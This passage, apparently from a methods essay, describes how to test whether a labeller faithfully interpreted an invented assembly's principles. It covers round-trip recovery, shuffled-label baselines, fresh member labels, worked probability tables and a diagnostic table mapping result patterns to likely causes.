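The faithful rewordings test whether the check flags harmless differences. Some should lead labellers to put sources ahead of plain language and others should lead them to do the reverse, because the invented assembly didn't rank those two principles. In *claimcheck*, software or a logical argument established that each rewrite kept its meaning. For an assembly's principles, only people can confirm this, preferably the assembly's members, and they will sometimes be wrong.

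The checker has to decide what counts as a flag before seeing any results. If every missing principle counted as one, even a faithful labeller would fail whenever the filter removed the doctor principle. A better rule would flag a recovered principle that is weaker than the original, contradicts it, or only shares its subject. A missing principle would instead lead to more items on that subject. Someone else should shuffle the sets of labels so that the person applying the rule doesn't know which contain a misreading.

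For the invented assembly, it would also be sensible to compare the round trip with a direct check, in which a strong model reads the four principles and the 200 labelled items and lists the labels that seem wrong. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of formal versions of statements from a mathematics textbook, uses both a blind round trip and a direct judge, which decides whether the formal version implies the original and whether the original implies the formal version. If the direct check catches as many planted misreadings as the round trip with no more false alarms, the round trip isn't worth the trouble. The results for Gemini make this a real possibility.

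### What shuffled labels reveal

Shuffled labels are unrelated to the assembly's principles, so any match between the recovered list and the text comes from guessing or luck. If the discoverer proposes "cite sources" in 15 of 20 shuffled runs, recovering it from the real labels is very weak evidence.

Luck matters more than one might expect when the annotator tests many candidates. In the invented table of candidates, "uses simpler words" matched the label on 88 of the 140 items to which it applied. An unrelated candidate would match about 70, with a standard deviation of

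√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.9

An unrelated candidate would match on 88 items about once in 650 tries. But if the annotator tests 400 unrelated candidates with the same coverage, the chance that at least one matches on 88 or more is nearly half. "Backs up claims with references" matched on 96 of 120 items, which would almost never happen by chance.

Candidates overlap, so these calculations are approximate. Rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels accounts for the overlap and shows how often a generous judge finds matches where there are none.

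### Fresh labels from the assembly's members

Testing the check on planted misreadings measures how well it performs in general. The best outside evidence of whether a particular labeller interpreted the principles correctly is a new set of labels from the assembly's members, who should not see the labeller's choices or the recovered principles before labelling.

Members can't label everything, so the checker should focus on principles that sensible people might read in more than one way. In the invented example, members label all 50 items on disputed questions. If five members judge each item, that is 250 judgments, or about six for each of 40 members. A random sample of 20 items from the full set would contain only two of the labeller's fairness mistakes on average, with an 11% chance of containing none.

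Choosing only items where two known readings disagree would be even more efficient, but an unsuspected reading might differ on other items. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two formal versions of a sentence about inserting an element into a list differed only when the inserted element was null. Labelling all 50 items makes members more likely to come across a case nobody had thought of.

The members agree with the labeller on 30 of the 50 items, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Labelling by coin toss would match the members on at least 30 items about one time in ten, so the total alone is weak evidence that the labeller was following the principle at all.

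The pattern of disagreement is more useful, because all 20 disagreements are on items where one response gives each side equal space and the other follows the evidence. A careless labeller would have spread 20 mistakes over all 50 items, with about 12 on the 30 items where both readings lead to the same choice, but this labeller made none on those 30. The labeller was therefore consistently applying a different reading, which "give each side equal space" describes well.

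The checker also needs to know how much members agree with each other. If a second panel of five agrees with the first on 45 of the 50 items, the labeller's agreement on 30 is clearly low. If the second panel agrees on only 32, the members don't share a single reading that the labeller could have found. Members should also vote on what the principle means, since a majority's labels can contradict its own reading of the text.

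Interpretations that pass the check also need some fresh labels, because that is the only way to discover false passes in real use. If members agree with the labeller on all 50 items randomly sampled from these cases, the true disagreement rate is probably below 6%.

### How much a pass or a flag changes

Suppose the checker tests 20 planted misreadings and 20 faithful versions, all invented. The check flags 14 of the misreadings and 3 of the faithful versions. Suppose also that 20% of interpretations are wrong before anyone runs the check. Out of 100 interpretations, the expected results are:

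| Interpretation | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Faithful | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 interpretations that pass, 6 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 8%. Of the 26 flagged, 14 are wrong, so a flag raises that chance to about 54%. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the members, but not to throw away the labels, since almost half of the flagged interpretations are faithful.

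These figures depend on the starting estimate, which will often be a guess.

| Chance of error beforehand | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% | 54% |
| 50% | 26% | 82% |

These estimates also depend on rates measured from only 20 cases each. The check caught 14 of 20 misreadings, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%, and flagged 3 of 20 faithful versions, with an interval of 5% to 36%. If both true rates were at the bad ends of their intervals, an interpretation that passed would have a 17% chance of being wrong and a flagged one only 25%, so the check would be nearly worthless. At the good ends, the chances would be 4% and 80%. Testing 100 misreadings would be affordable if models write the labels, and catching 70 of them would narrow the first interval to about 60% to 78%.

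The check can catch most misreadings overall and still miss most misreadings of one principle. Suppose each of the four invented principles has five of the 20 planted misreadings, and the check catches five for fairness, four for sources, four for plain language and one for the doctor principle, or 14 in total. For the doctor principle, the check flags 20% of misreadings and 15% of faithful versions, so if the chance of error was 20% before the check, a pass lowers it only to 19%. Five cases are far too few to rely on, but a result like this would be a good reason to write more doctor items and have members label them directly.

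Planted misreadings may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because whoever invents a misreading can put it into words. A labeller's natural misreading may be a vague habit that no short principle describes. The 70% figure is therefore probably optimistic. Natural misreadings that members discover later should be added to the next round of testing.

### From results to causes

The two round trips and the comparison with members' labels each give a high or low result, which makes eight possible patterns, and each pattern suggests where to look first. In the table below, label agreement is high if the recovered list reproduces held-out labels much more accurately than a model without principles does. Principle match is high if an independent judge finds strict matches for the principles being tested, and finds more of them than when the labels are shuffled. Member agreement is high if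 members agree with the labeller about as often as they agree with each other. The checker should set all three thresholds in advance.

A pattern usually has more than one possible cause, and it matters who diagnoses it. When *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 for diagnosis alone, the share of rules that finally passed rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife. The next steps in the table therefore mostly test the suspected cause. The invented labeller who read "fairly" as equal space has high label agreement but low principle match and low member agreement on fairness.

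| Label agreement | Principle match | Member agreement | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A faithful interpretation of the principles tested | Test rare principles with written items |
| High | High | Low | A false pass, from a shared misreading or a vague word | Use a different discoverer and ask for observable features |
| High | Low | High | A false alarm, from a lost principle, a surface feature or a strict judge | Check the relevance threshold, and add items that separate the features |
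| High | Low | Low | A consistent misreading | Show members the recovered principle, correct the written reading and relabel |
| Low | High | High | A missing priority or exception, or a weak executor | Try a priority vote and another executor |
| Low | High | Low | Unreliable labels, with familiar principles that the discoverer guessed | Have the labeller repeat some items, and compare with shuffled labels |
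| Low | Low | High | Failed recovery from good labels | Add items or change the discovery method, and rely on members' labels meanwhile |
| Low | Low | Low | Careless labelling, or a principle too unclear to apply consistently | Have the labeller repeat some items, and ask members to clarify the principle |
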